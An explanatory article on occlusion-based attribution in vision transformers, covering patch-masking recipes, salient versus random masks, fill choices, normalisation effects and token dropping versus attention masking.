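# Occlusion-based attribution in vision transformers: masking salient, non-salient and random patches across network depth

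## Vision transformers, patch masking and attribution scores

Occlusion-based attribution is a way to find which parts of an image a neural network uses. A researcher hides part of the image, runs the network again and compares the output with the output for the intact image. If a classifier stops recognising a dog once a grey square covers the dog's face, the face contributed to the original answer. A region's attribution is the score calculated from this comparison.

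Occlusion-based attribution is older than the vision transformer but suits it well, because the model cuts its input into square patches that are convenient to hide. Researchers can also compare the network's hidden activations, the intermediate vectors it computes, to study at what depth a region matters.

### One image through a ViT-B/16

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT). ViT-B/16, the "Base" model with 16-pixel patches, has 12 layers and about 86 million parameters.

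A vision transformer can divide a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph of a dog into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The model multiplies this list by a learned matrix to get a vector, also of length 768 in this model size. It then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that differs for each place in the grid. The sum is the patch's token. If patch 33, in the third row and fifth column, shows the dog's ear, token 33 describes only that square and its position at this stage.

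The model adds one more token to the sequence, the class token, so 197 tokens enter the first layer. The class token starts as a learned vector that doesn't correspond to any patch, and the model later uses it to make its prediction.

Each layer begins with self-attention, the step in which tokens exchange information. From every token the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It compares each query with every key, and the match decides how much of each value flows to the token that issued the query:

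$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)V$$

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and D_h is the length of a query. The softmax function turns each row of scaled dot products into positive weights that add up to 1. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) divides the dot products by √D_h because large values might otherwise push the softmax into a range where its gradients almost vanish. ViT-B/16 runs 12 of these operations, called heads, in parallel in every layer, each with queries of length 64, and then merges their outputs.

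A small two-layer network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then processes each token separately. Neither step overwrites the token. Each adds its result to what was there before, through a so-called residual connection:

$$z'_\ell=\text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1}))+z_{\ell-1},\qquad z_\ell=\text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell))+z'_\ell$$

Here z_ℓ is the set of tokens after layer ℓ, MSA is the multi-head attention step and LN is a rescaling of each token. After layer 12, the model passes only the class token to a classifier, which produces one number, called a logit, for each class. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities.

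Attention can span the whole image from the first layer on. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far each head reaches and found that some heads attend to most of the image in the lowest layers. Information about the ear can therefore spread from token 33 to other tokens early. But residual connections also carry the token's original content forward. In *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, Englebert, Stassin and colleagues use hidden activations to decide which patches to mask together, relying on each token keeping a link to its place in the image up to the end of the model.

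### From a grey square to a formula

The experiment goes back to convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether such a network locates the object or relies on the surrounding context. They slid a grey square across test images and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. For a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". Plotting the probabilities over all positions gives a map of the regions that matter. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a later variant that filled the square with random pixel values instead of grey.

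In symbols, the occlusion attribution of a set of patches S is

$$A(S)=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S})$$

where x is the intact image, x_∖S is the image with the patches in S removed, and f is whatever number the researcher reads off the model. A positive score means that the patches raised f. A negative score means that f was higher without them.

The choice of f can change how important a patch appears. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) defines the score on the logit of the class in question, while Zeiler and Fergus's maps show its probability. Suppose a model has only two classes, with logits 4 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", so that "dog" has a probability of 0.98. If masking some patches raises the "cat" logit to 4 and leaves the "dog" logit unchanged, the probability of "dog" falls to 0.5. The hidden patches then appear important for "dog" if f is the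 probability, but irrelevant if f is the logit.

Masking a patch means either replacing its pixels with a fill, such as black or blur, or dropping its token. The model's output may then change because of how the patch was masked rather than because its content was lost, an effect called missingness bias.

### Four ways to turn masks into patch scores

Each mask gives one number for one set of patches. To score each of the 196 patches, a researcher has to combine the results of many masks, and there are several ways to do this. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, sorted 26 methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they examine and how they summarise the results. Their notation makes the ways of combining results easy to compare. Let u(K) be the model's score when only the patches in the set K stay visible, D the full set of d patches, and ∅ the empty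 set.

The simplest method is to delete one patch at a time and score patch i as u(D) − u(D without i). This is the sliding square, aligned to the patch grid. It takes 196 masked runs plus one on the intact image, far fewer than masking each of the 50,176 pixels in turn.

The reverse approach inserts one patch into an otherwise empty image and scores it as u({i}) − u(∅). This takes just as little compute, but the model's input is now a single square of 16 by 16 pixels with nothing around it, which is very different from any photograph in its training data.

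A third recipe hides many patches at once, at random, and averages. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of a pixel as the average score over all random masks that leave it visible. Their procedure runs as follows:

- draw a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to visible or hidden with equal chance;
- enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount;
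- multiply the image by this mask, run the model and note the class score;
- repeat, and average the masks, weighting each by its score and correcting for how often a mask shows a pixel on average.

The original weighted-average method used 4,000 masks for one convolutional network and 8,000 for another. Englebert and colleagues adapted it to vision transformers, using up to 1,024 masks that each kept 98 of the 196 tokens. They derived these masks from clusters in the model's activations rather than drawing them at random.

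*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which also starts from many masked copies but fits a linear model to the results. For images, LIME masks superpixels, which are irregular patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The linear model predicts the network's score from which superpixels are visible, and the weight of each superpixel is its contribution. A penalty usually keeps the number of non-zero weights small. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists as drawbacks that the linear model can differ a lot from the network and that every image needs its own fit.

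Shapley values, the fourth recipe, come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the patches are the players and the class score is the winnings:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{K\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\binom{d-1}{|K|}^{-1}\big(u(K\cup\{i\})-u(K)\big)$$

The bracketed term on the right is what patch i adds to a set K that lacks it. The formula averages this gain over all sets of the same size, and then over all sizes. The scores of all patches therefore add up to u(D) − u(∅), two patches with identical effects get the same score, and a patch that never changes u gets zero.

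Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating every subset of patches. An image of 196 patches has 2^196 subsets, about 10^59, so nobody computes the values exactly. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, found that KernelSHAP, a standard sampling method, needed more than 100,000 samples to converge for a ViT. They trained a second transformer to predict the values in one pass. The shapiq software tutorial *Explaining a Vision Transformer* makes the problem smaller by using a model with only nine patches, which have 512 subsets.

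These recipes are more closely related than they look. Covert and colleagues showed that LIME's linear fit, without the penalty, reproduces several of the others if one changes the weight given to each masked copy. Counting only the intact image and the copies that lack a single patch gives the delete-one score. Counting only the empty image and the copies with a single patch gives the insert-one score. A particular weighting by the number of visible patches gives the Shapley value. The recipes therefore differ largely in how much of the image is visible when they test a patch. Deleting one patch tests it in a nearly complete image, while Shapley values give every level of visibility the same total weight, including levels at which hardly anything remains.

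### When two patches carry the same evidence

The attribution scores can differ widely. For example, suppose the model gives the class a score of 1 if at least one of patches A and B is visible, and 0 if both are masked. The patches could be a dog's two eyes, either of which is enough for recognition.

Deleting patch A leaves the model's score at 1 because patch B is still there, so A's attribution is 1 − 1 = 0, and B's is also 0. Inserting A into an empty image raises the score from 0 to 1, so A's attribution is 1, and B's is also 1. The Shapley value averages the gain from adding a patch to an empty image, which is 1, and the gain from adding it when the other patch is already there, which is 0, so each patch gets 0.5.

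The opposite case, in which the model needs both patches, turns the first two results round:

| Score of each patch | Either patch suffices | Both patches needed |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one | 0 | 1 |
| Insert one | 1 | 0 |
| RISE, each patch visible half the time | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. Deletion measures whether a patch is necessary when all the others are present, and insertion measures whether it is sufficient alone. The Shapley value divides the credit fairly, but it is 0.5 in both columns, so it cannot distinguish a redundant patch from an indispensable one. That requires a score for the pair, such as u({A,B}) − u({A}) − u({B}) + u(∅), which is −1 when the patches duplicate each other and +1 when both are needed. The shapiq tutorial computes such pairwise interactions alongside the Shapley values.

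RISE can give a high score to a patch that the model ignores. If we add such a patch, C, to A and B, three quarters of the masks that show C also show A or B, so C gets a RISE score of 0.75 in the first column. Covert and colleagues trace this to RISE averaging over the masks that include a patch without subtracting the average over those that exclude it. A RISE map can rank patches, but a high value alone does not show that a patch contributes.

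The example also explains why much research on vision transformers masks patches in groups. Hiding A and B together lowers the score by 1, although hiding either one alone doesn't change it. If an object covers forty patches, hiding any one of them may well have little effect on the score, and an attribution map made by hiding one patch at a time would then be almost blank over the object.

### Deletion and insertion scores

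The deletion score and the insertion score, two of the most common measures in this field, can be confused with the recipes above because of their names. They rate a whole attribution map rather than a single patch, by testing whether the patches or pixels the map ranks highest are the ones that affect the model's output.

Petsiuk and colleagues defined the deletion and insertion scores. For the deletion score, one removes the top-ranked pixels step by step, records the class probability after each step, and plots it against the fraction of pixels removed. The score is the area under this curve. A good attribution map ranks the important pixels first, so the curve drops fast and the area is small. For the insertion score, one starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

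On ResNet50, a convolutional network, RISE reached a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727, compared with 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME and 0.142 and 0.662 for a sliding window of 64 by 64 pixels. The three methods rank in the same order on both measures, which is somewhat reassuring. However, RISE builds its maps by darkening pixels to zero, and the deletion score also removes pixels by setting them to zero. If the network reacts to black areas as such, that reaction can affect both the map and its score.

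Deletion and insertion do not always favour the same kind of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that the early steps of deletion stay near the original image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary baseline far from it. Maps that pick out a few regions sharply do better on deletion, while maps that spread out do better on insertion because they bring in secondary evidence sooner. Englebert and colleagues computed both scores with four baselines, which is sensible when the baseline is arbitrary.

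### The salient, non-salient and random mask

A deletion curve uses many masks, but much of the work on vision transformers compares the effects of a few large ones. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) established this approach in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* with PatchDrop, which sets all pixels in the chosen patches to zero. Hiding 100 of 196 patches, for example, removes 51% of the image. They chose the patches in three ways, using a ranking based on another vision transformer's attention.

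The salient mask hides the highest-ranked patches, which usually cover the main object, to test whether the model can classify the image without them. If it still predicts the right class, the background or the rest of the object was enough.

The non-salient mask removes the lowest-ranked patches. This tests whether the model relies on the background and, when the mask is large, whether the object alone is enough.

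The random mask hides patches without regard to their content. It is a baseline for the other masks because it shows the effect of losing a given number of patches, wherever they are. It therefore has to hide the same number of patches as the mask it is compared with. Matching the masks by share of saliency would not ensure this, because half of the foreground information may be in only 10% of the pixels, as Naseer and colleagues note.

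Redundancy makes the results of all three kinds of masking harder to interpret. In the earlier example, the model needs only A or B. If the ranking puts A near the top and B near the bottom, a small salient mask hides only A, so the output does not change and A looks unimportant. A random mask over half the patches hides both only about a quarter of the time. With five interchangeable patches, the chance of hiding them all drops to about 3%. A model can therefore depend entirely on the object and still be accurate under most random masks. Good accuracy under random masking is evidence that the needed information exists in several places, but it gives little indication of where those places are.

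### Where the mask goes in and where the effect comes out

The methods described so far hide patches at the input and read the class score at the end. Researchers can also mask or measure at other layers, so studies that vary "depth" may be varying either the masking layer, where the researcher intervenes, or the reading layer, where the researcher measures the effect. When Naseer and colleagues compare class tokens for intact and masked images, they mask pixels before the first layer and read the class token after the last.

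If a researcher hides a dog's ear in an image and measures the change at every layer, the results show how the loss of the ear spreads through the network, but not which layer uses the ear, because a change at layer 8 may only be carried over from layer 2.

A researcher could instead leave the image unchanged, remove token 33 just before layer 8 and read the output. By then, seven rounds of attention may have copied information about the ear into other tokens. If the output does not change, the ear may be irrelevant, or other tokens may already hold its information. An unchanged output is much easier to interpret when the patch is masked at the input, because no other token has yet received anything from it. Some methods avoid the ambiguity by acting at all layers. Covert and colleagues, for example, block attention to the hidden patches in every layer, so their content never reaches the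 rest of the network.

What the researcher measures matters as much as where in the network they measure it. A class score is a single number, so the sign of its change shows whether the removed patches helped or harmed the class. A hidden state in ViT-B/16 is a vector of 768 numbers for each token. Covert and colleagues observe that removal can explain a hidden layer just as it can explain a prediction, but the researcher must first decide how to turn the change in a vector into a score. A common choice is the distance between the vectors before and after removal, which measures how much the state changed but not which class, if any, the change favours.

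Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of images with a grey square and measured the effect on both a feature's activity and the classifier's output. The two measurements did not always agree. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in layer 5 of their network became less active when the square covered the lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier was most sensitive to covering the wheel. An attribution map for that feature would therefore have been a poor guide to the prediction.

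They also made an early comparison between chosen and random masks at two layers. In five pictures of dogs, they covered the left eye, the right eye, the nose or a random part, and measured how consistently the hidden features changed from dog to dog. Lower scores mean more consistent changes. At layer 5, the eyes and nose scored between 0.067 and 0.079, against 0.107 for random parts. At layer 7, the gap had almost closed, at 0.068 to 0.069 against 0.073, so a researcher who had read only that layer would have missed the difference. Five dogs are too few to draw firm conclusions from.

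In a vision transformer, hidden states can change without changing the output at all. The classifier uses only the class token after layer 12. Masking at that point can alter all 196 patch tokens by any amount without affecting the prediction, because there is no later layer to pass those changes to the class token.

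## Choosing which patches to mask and how to remove them

A masking experiment requires choosing which patches to hide and how to remove them. The patches can be salient, non-salient or random, and they can be removed by, for example, replacing them with black squares or dropping their tokens. Almost any selection can be combined with almost any removal method, so two experiments that both "mask the salient patches" may have little in common.

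### Saliency from another model's attention

Naseer and colleagues ranked patches using DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, from *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021). During training, a "student" network receives small and large crops of a photograph, while a "teacher" network receives only the large ones. The student learns to match the teacher's output for a different crop, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The training doesn't mark where objects are, but the class token's attention in the last layer tends to concentrate on them.

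To get a saliency map, one compares the class token's query in the last layer with the keys of all the patches. *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era*, a survey from 2024, writes this for one attention head as

$$\alpha_{\text{CLS}}=q_{\text{CLS}}\cdot K^{\top}$$

which gives one score per patch, and then averages the scores over all heads. Caron and colleagues looked at the heads one by one, because different heads attend to different objects or parts. They kept the patches that together held 60% of a head's attention and compared this mask with outlines that people had drawn for the PASCAL VOC12 dataset. Their measure was the Jaccard similarity, the area that two masks share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. DINO's best head scored 45.9 out of 100 in a small model with 16-pixel patches. The same architecture trained with labels scored 27.3, and the random baseline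 22.0.

Two masks of equal size with a Jaccard similarity of 0.459 share about 63% of their area. A typical DINO mask is therefore a useful guess at where the object is, but over a third of it may lie on the background. The score is for the best head, which has to be chosen using the human outlines, so a researcher who averages over heads can't assume the same overlap.

The maps can also come from models other than DINO and from layers before the last. *Teaching Matters* (2022) repeated the 60% test at every layer of models with different kinds of training. MoCo, MAE and BEiT, which also need no labels, could all produce maps comparable with DINO's. In models trained with labels, and in CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, the late layers did much worse than in the label-free models, but the early and middle layers were closer. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties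 in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) looks for object information beyond DINO's final layer. It clusters attention heads and picks the cluster with the highest proportion of final-layer heads.

The class token may not be the best token to base a ranking on either. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) reports a test on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that masked the top-ranked tokens step by step and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where a smaller area means a better ranking. For DINO, a ranking based on the class token scored 0.56, one based on the token at the centre of the image scored 0.45, and one based on a random token scored 0.88. The central token may do well because ImageNet photographs often have the object in the middle.

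Under all these variants, "salient" means that some other model attends to the patch, but the tested model may not rely on it. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that patches important to one model can matter little to another. They made LIME maps for a small vision transformer, ViT-S, and for the convolutional network ResNet-50, then removed the top-ranked patches from ViT-S's input and counted how often its prediction changed. Predictions changed most often when the patches were chosen with ViT-S's own map, followed by the map of a second ViT-S trained from a different random start. They rarely changed when the patches were chosen with the ResNet-50's map or at random. DINO shares its architecture with many of the models that researchers test with it, so its ranking may transfer better than the ResNet-50's did, but that needs checking for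 each model.

The same problem affects comparisons between architectures. For their main experiments, Jain and colleagues averaged a ResNet-50's saliency map over each patch, ranked the patches by the result, and masked the same patches in both the ResNet and the transformer. However, the ranking reflects what matters to a ResNet-50, so the salient mask may well have matched the patches important to the ResNet better than those important to the transformer.

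Some methods let the guiding model decide the size of the mask as well. *TinyDrop* (2025) describes a way to save computing time in which a small model scores the patches for a larger one. The fraction of tokens to drop is

$$r=\min\left(r_{\max},\; r_{\max}\cdot\left(\frac{c}{\tau}\right)^{\gamma}\right)$$

where c is the small model's confidence, r_max is the largest fraction allowed, and τ and γ are settings. This makes sense for saving time, because an easy image needs fewer tokens. In an attribution experiment it would be a problem: easy images would lose the most patches, and the effect of the mask would be mixed up with the difficulty of the image.

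### Outlines drawn by people

An outline drawn by a person doesn't depend on any model, so it avoids circularity. A patch is then "salient" if it lies on an object that people have marked. This definition suits questions about the object itself, such as whether a model needs to see the owner to recognise the dog.

Jain and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on MS-COCO, a dataset in which annotators drew boxes around 80 kinds of object. They took the 21,634 validation images that contain people, hid the area inside each "person" box, and compared the model's predictions for all other objects before and after. They left an area visible if it also fell inside another object's box, to avoid removing that object too. Boxes are less precise than outlines, so they also include some of the background around each person.

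Outlines and boxes only mark patches as inside or outside the object, so they don't show which 20 patches of a 40-patch dog to hide first. The size of the mask also depends on the size of the object, which may cover 10 patches in one photograph and 150 in the next.

The regions people consider important may also differ from those the model uses. Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2023) point out in *VISION DIFFMASK* that agreement with human annotations measures how plausible an attribution looks to people, not how faithful it is to the model. For example, a model might recognise boats mainly by the water around them. Masking by outline can reveal this, because hiding the boat would then harm recognition less than hiding the background, but only if the researcher doesn't assume in advance that the outline marks what the model uses.

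Nobody needs to draw an object's outline when its shape is already known. *Cloak* (Piseno, Tevet and Liu, 2026) hides a robot's gripper from the camera on its wrist. It calculates which pixels the gripper covers from the robot's joint positions, its 3D model and the camera's parameters. During training, it also adds random shapes to the mask and cuts random holes in it so that the model does not overfit to the gripper's silhouette. The same concern applies to any mask that follows an object's outline, since masking a dog this way still leaves the dog's shape visible.

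### The tested model's own attribution map

The third source is an attribution map of the model under test. A patch is now "salient" if an attribution method indicates that the model relies on it. This definition is the closest of the three to what the researcher wants to know, but it also introduces circularity. If a method ranks patches by how much the class score falls when they are hidden, hiding the top-ranked patches will usually lower the class score. This result shows that the ranking works, but it is weak evidence about anything else because the researcher chose the patches for that effect.

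*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) makes reasonable use of such a test to compare two token rankings, one from Grad-CAM, which weights a network's activations by their gradients, and one from a new measure called token influence. It masks the top 1, 3, 5, 10 or 20 tokens in each ranking and records the model's confidence in the correct class. Masking by token influence lowered confidence more in all three models, which is a good reason to prefer it to Grad-CAM. These drops could not show that the models depend on a handful of patches more than expected, because that would require a ranking from another source.

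The circularity is part of VISION DIFFMASK's design. Nalmpantis and colleagues train small networks to predict a mask from the hidden states of the model under test. The training hides as many patches as possible while keeping the model's predicted probabilities close to the original ones. The model is therefore expected to keep its prediction when the hidden patches are removed, so the size and position of the remaining set are more informative than whether the prediction changes.

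But that set may not be unique. Nalmpantis and colleagues also trained a vision transformer to count the red squares in a 3 by 3 grid. The model can do this by counting the red squares directly, or by counting all the others and subtracting from nine. These two sets of patches don't overlap, and either is enough to get the right answer. An attribution map that highlights only the red squares may therefore be correct for one trained model and wrong for another.

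A model's own map can also be poor. Covert and colleagues computed deletion scores on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, for a model they had fine-tuned to handle missing patches. Their Shapley estimates scored 0.691 (lower is better), last-layer attention 0.793, and Grad-CAM 0.937, hardly better than a random ranking at 0.951. A "salient" mask built from that Grad-CAM map would act much like a random mask, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model has no preferred patches. Last-layer attention did better, but it gives only one map per image, regardless of class.

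### Saliency share and patch count

After scoring each patch, the researcher has to decide how many to hide. They can fix either the number of patches or the saliency share, which is the fraction of the image's total score that the hidden patches hold. Naseer and colleagues fix the saliency share by selecting the patches that contain the top or lowest Q% of what they call foreground information.

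The two can differ enormously. In Naseer and colleagues' example of an image with half of its foreground information in 10% of its pixels, the top 20 of the 196 patches hold half of the total score, and the other 176 patches hold the other half:

| Mask | Patches hidden | Saliency share hidden | Patches still visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salient, by share | 20 | 50% | 176 |
| Non-salient, by share | 176 | 50% | 20 |
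| Non-salient, by count | 20 | at most 5.7% | 176 |

The last row follows from the other two. If the 176 low-ranked patches had equal scores, any 20 of them would account for 20/176 of the remaining half, or 5.7% of the total. The lowest 20 account for less if the scores are unequal.

When both masks hide the same share of the saliency, the salient mask in this example hides 20 patches and the non-salient mask hides 176. If the model did worse under the non-salient mask, the reason could be that the background matters or that 90% of the image was gone. Each mask also needs its own random mask of the same size for comparison. Using equal patch counts removes these problems, but the two masks then hide very different shares of the saliency.

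The two are easy to confuse because both are described in terms of "information." Naseer and colleagues define "information loss" as the number of dropped patches divided by the total number. A mask with 50% information loss therefore hides 98 patches, while a mask that covers 50% of the foreground information hides 20 in the example above.

The number of patches can also change sharply with the threshold. Suppose the 176 low-ranked patches have equal scores, each about 0.28% of the total. A salient mask then covers half of the saliency with 20 patches, 60% (the threshold in the DINO experiment) with 56, and 90% with 161.

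Rescaling the scores can change each patch's share of the saliency without changing the ranking. Many programs subtract the lowest score from all the scores when they rescale the map to run from 0 to 1, and *TinyDrop* includes this step. In the example, it would reduce the 176 equal scores to zero, and the top 20 patches would hold 100% of the saliency instead of 50%. This would change which patches are hidden by masks defined by share, but not by masks that depend only on rank. A share also makes sense only for scores that are never negative, so one has to calculate it from attention weights after the softmax, not from the raw dot products in the survey's formula.

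### From a pixel mask to a patch mask

A vision transformer divides the image along a fixed grid, so an object's outline can cover some patches only partly. A black fill can cover any set of pixels, but removing whole tokens requires a rule for these patches. Piseno and colleagues mask a patch if more than half of its pixels fall inside the outline, while Jain and colleagues drop a patch if any part of it does.

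A square of 14 by 14 pixels centred on the corner where four patches meet covers 49 of the 256 pixels in each patch, or 19%. The majority rule hides none of these patches, while the strict rule hides all four, removing 1,024 pixels to cover a region of 196. The majority rule can therefore miss thin things such as a dog's lead or a bird's legs, and leave pieces of the object visible along its edges. The strict rule removes some background with the object. Jain and colleagues note that their transformer lost slightly more of the image than the ResNet did when the regions didn't line up with the grid.

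### What remains of a filled patch

With the patches selected, the next choice is how to remove them. The simplest method is to overwrite their pixels with a fill. The token that enters the first layer is then

$$t=Wx+b+p$$

where x is the list of colour values in the patch, W is the learned matrix, b is a learned bias and p is the position embedding. Some descriptions leave out the bias, for example the one that Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Transformer Visualization*, give, but common implementations include it.

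If every value in x is zero, the term Wx disappears but b + p remains. The patch therefore still has a token that encodes its position in the grid, and other tokens can still attend to it. The model processes a black square as input, even though a person may see it as an absence. Nalmpantis and colleagues make this point about black patches, which a vision transformer has never learned to ignore.

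Any single-colour fill works the same way, because Wx + b is then the same vector for every masked patch and only the position embedding differs. Covert and colleagues observe that fine-tuning a model on zeroed patches is equivalent to giving it a fixed mask token, a vector that marks a patch as missing. Without fine-tuning, the vector is the same, but the model has not learned that it marks a missing patch.

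One could also set the token to zero instead of the pixels. Zeroing it before the model adds the position embedding p leaves only p. Zeroing it afterwards removes the position too, but the token stays in the sequence. If its key is also zero, its dot product with every query is 0, but it still receives some attention because the softmax uses exponentials and e⁰ = 1. From the first layer on, the model also adds new content to it.

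### Zero before and after normalisation

Whether a pixel set to zero is black depends on whether the researcher sets it before or after normalising the image for the model. A common normalisation for ImageNet scales the colour values to between 0 and 1, subtracts the dataset's mean for each channel (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green, 0.406 for blue) and divides by the standard deviation (0.229, 0.224, 0.225).

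| Where the program writes zero | Colour of the patch | Values the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Before normalisation | black | −2.12, −2.04, −1.80 |
| After normalisation | mean colour, a medium grey | 0, 0, 0 |

Setting a patch's pixels to zero makes the patch black if done before normalisation, but gives it the mean colour used for normalisation if done after. Only zeroing after normalisation makes the term Wx zero. Black gives a vector that depends on W and is fairly far from the average input. Some vision transformers use 0.5 for all the means and standard deviations, so black becomes −1 and zero corresponds to an exact mid-grey.

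Naseer and colleagues set the pixels to zero and describe the result as black, which is consistent with zeroing before normalisation. Zeroing the normalised image would instead fill the masked patches with the mean colour. Because "zero" alone is ambiguous, a paper should state the fill colour and whether masking happens before or after normalisation.

### Blur, noise, borrowed pixels and learned vectors

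Besides black and the mean colour, Jain and colleagues tried a random colour for each image, a random colour for each pixel, and blur. In a separate experiment, they repeated LIME with eight fill colours, setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum.

Blurring a patch keeps some of its content. Jain and colleagues used a Gaussian blur with a window of 21 by 21 pixels and a standard deviation of 10. A pixel at the middle of the window's edge still has about 61% of the weight of the central pixel, so the result is close to a plain average over the window. This removes fine texture but leaves large areas of colour, and Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise the object when the whole image was blurred. If a model's prediction stays the same after blurring, the hidden patches may be unimportant, or their blurred versions may be sufficient. Since the window is wider than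 a patch, a blurred patch also contains colour from its neighbours.

Noise removes the content fully but adds sharp texture that the original may not have had. Random colours average out close to mid-grey over the 256 pixels of a patch, so noise and grey differ mainly in fine detail. Noise also gives every masked patch a different vector, and these vectors change with each draw, so one should average the result over several draws. A constant colour doesn't require this.

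Real pixels from elsewhere look more natural. Covert and colleagues tested random patches from other images in the dataset, but such a patch may contain evidence for another class. If a patch of cat fur replaces the dog's ear, the "dog" score can fall because the ear is missing or because the fur was added. Piseno and colleagues fill the gripper's area with a shifted copy of the same image, mainly because the holes they cut in the mask would otherwise reveal the gripper. This keeps the colours and textures typical of the scene, but in an attribution experiment the shift could copy part of the object into the gap.

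A learned vector is a fill that an algorithm chooses. Nalmpantis and colleagues replace each patch by

$$\hat{x}_i=z_i\,x_i+(1-z_i)\,b$$

where z_i is 1 for a patch to keep and 0 for a patch to hide, and b is here the learned fill, not the embedding bias. One vector serves for the whole dataset, so it cannot store the content of any single image. But the training chooses b together with the masks so that the predictions change as little as possible. It is neutral only in that sense, and another training objective would give another vector.

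Covert and colleagues change the model instead of the fill. They fine-tune a copy of the classifier, called a surrogate, on images with random patches missing. For every training image they draw the number of visible patches evenly between 0 and 196, and train the surrogate to match the original model's prediction for the full image. The best possible surrogate g satisfies

$$g(x_K)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\mid x_K\right]$$

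where x_K stands for the visible patches. If only a dog's ear is visible, g gives the average of the original model's predictions over all the images that could contain this ear in this place. This is a precise definition of what it means not to know the remaining patches, which no colour can offer. The drawback is that the results then describe the surrogate, which may not use the image in the same way as the original model.

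### Dropping the token

A vision transformer does not need a fill, because its attention layers accept a sequence of any length. The researcher can instead delete the tokens of the hidden patches before the first layer. The remaining tokens must keep their original position embeddings, as they do in the implementation by Jain and colleagues. If the program renumbered them, the dog's paw might get the position of its ear.

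Dropping 100 of 196 patches shortens the sequence from 197 tokens to 97 and reduces the query-key pairs in each attention head from 38,809 to 9,409, which also saves time. But images in the same batch usually need sequences of equal length. When their masks differ in size, Jain and colleagues add dummy tokens to the shorter sequences and block attention to them.

Dropping does not restore the situation before the mask, because the attention that went to the dropped tokens has to go somewhere else. Suppose the class token gave 0.30 of its attention in the first layer to the patches that are now missing. The softmax makes the remaining weights add up to 1 again, so each of them becomes

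$$a'_j=\frac{a_j}{1-0.30}\approx 1.43\,a_j$$

A visible patch that had a weight of 0.07 now has 0.10. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) describes the same global rescaling and warns that its effect can be considerable if the masked token had a large weight.

Under a fill, the masked tokens remain in the competition. In the intact image, the visible tokens account for 0.70 of the softmax's denominator and the masked ones for 0.30. The fill changes the keys of the masked tokens and replaces the 0.30 by some other amount s. Every visible weight is then divided by 0.70 + s:

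| Treatment | Attention on masked patches | Visible patch that had 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact image | 0.30 | 0.070 |
| Tokens dropped | 0 | 0.100 |
| Fill that attracts little attention (s = 0.10) | 0.125 | 0.088 |
| Fill that attracts a lot (s = 0.60) | 0.46 | 0.054 |
| Weights zeroed after the softmax | 0 | 0.070 |

A fill can thus raise or lower the influence of the visible patches without changing their pixels. It also contributes its own values to the class token. In the fourth row, nearly half of what the class token receives comes from patches that the researcher meant to remove.

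The last row is a different operation that looks similar in code. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* masks tokens by setting their columns in the attention matrix to zero. If the program doesn't rescale the remaining weights, they add up to 0.70, and the class token receives a weaker signal from this head than it would from any intact image. Covert and colleagues tested masking after the softmax as a separate method, and note that programs often implement dropout for vision transformers this way.

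These figures hold for a single attention head in the first layer, where the visible tokens enter unchanged. By the second layer, their queries and keys have changed, so multiplying the old weights by 1.43 no longer gives the new ones.

### Why masking attention in every layer equals dropping the token

Attention masking keeps all 197 tokens in the sequence but stops the others from reading the hidden ones. Before the softmax, the program adds a term to every query-key score:

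$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}+M\right)V,\qquad M_{ij}=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if patch } j \text{ is hidden}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Since e^(−∞) = 0, a hidden patch gets a weight of exactly zero, and the softmax distributes all the attention among the visible tokens. Covert and colleagues use a large negative number instead of minus infinity, which has the same effect if the exponential is too small for the computer to represent.

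Piseno and colleagues state that this is equivalent to dropping the tokens. One can check it layer by layer by comparing a run that drops the tokens with a run that masks them:

1. Before the first layer, the visible tokens are the same in both runs, because they have the same pixels and the same position embeddings.
2. If the visible tokens are the same before a layer, so are their queries, keys and values. The hidden tokens contribute nothing to the softmax in one run and don't exist in the other, so the attention step gives every visible token the same result.
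3. The rescaling, the residual connection and the MLP treat each token separately, so the visible tokens are still the same after the layer.

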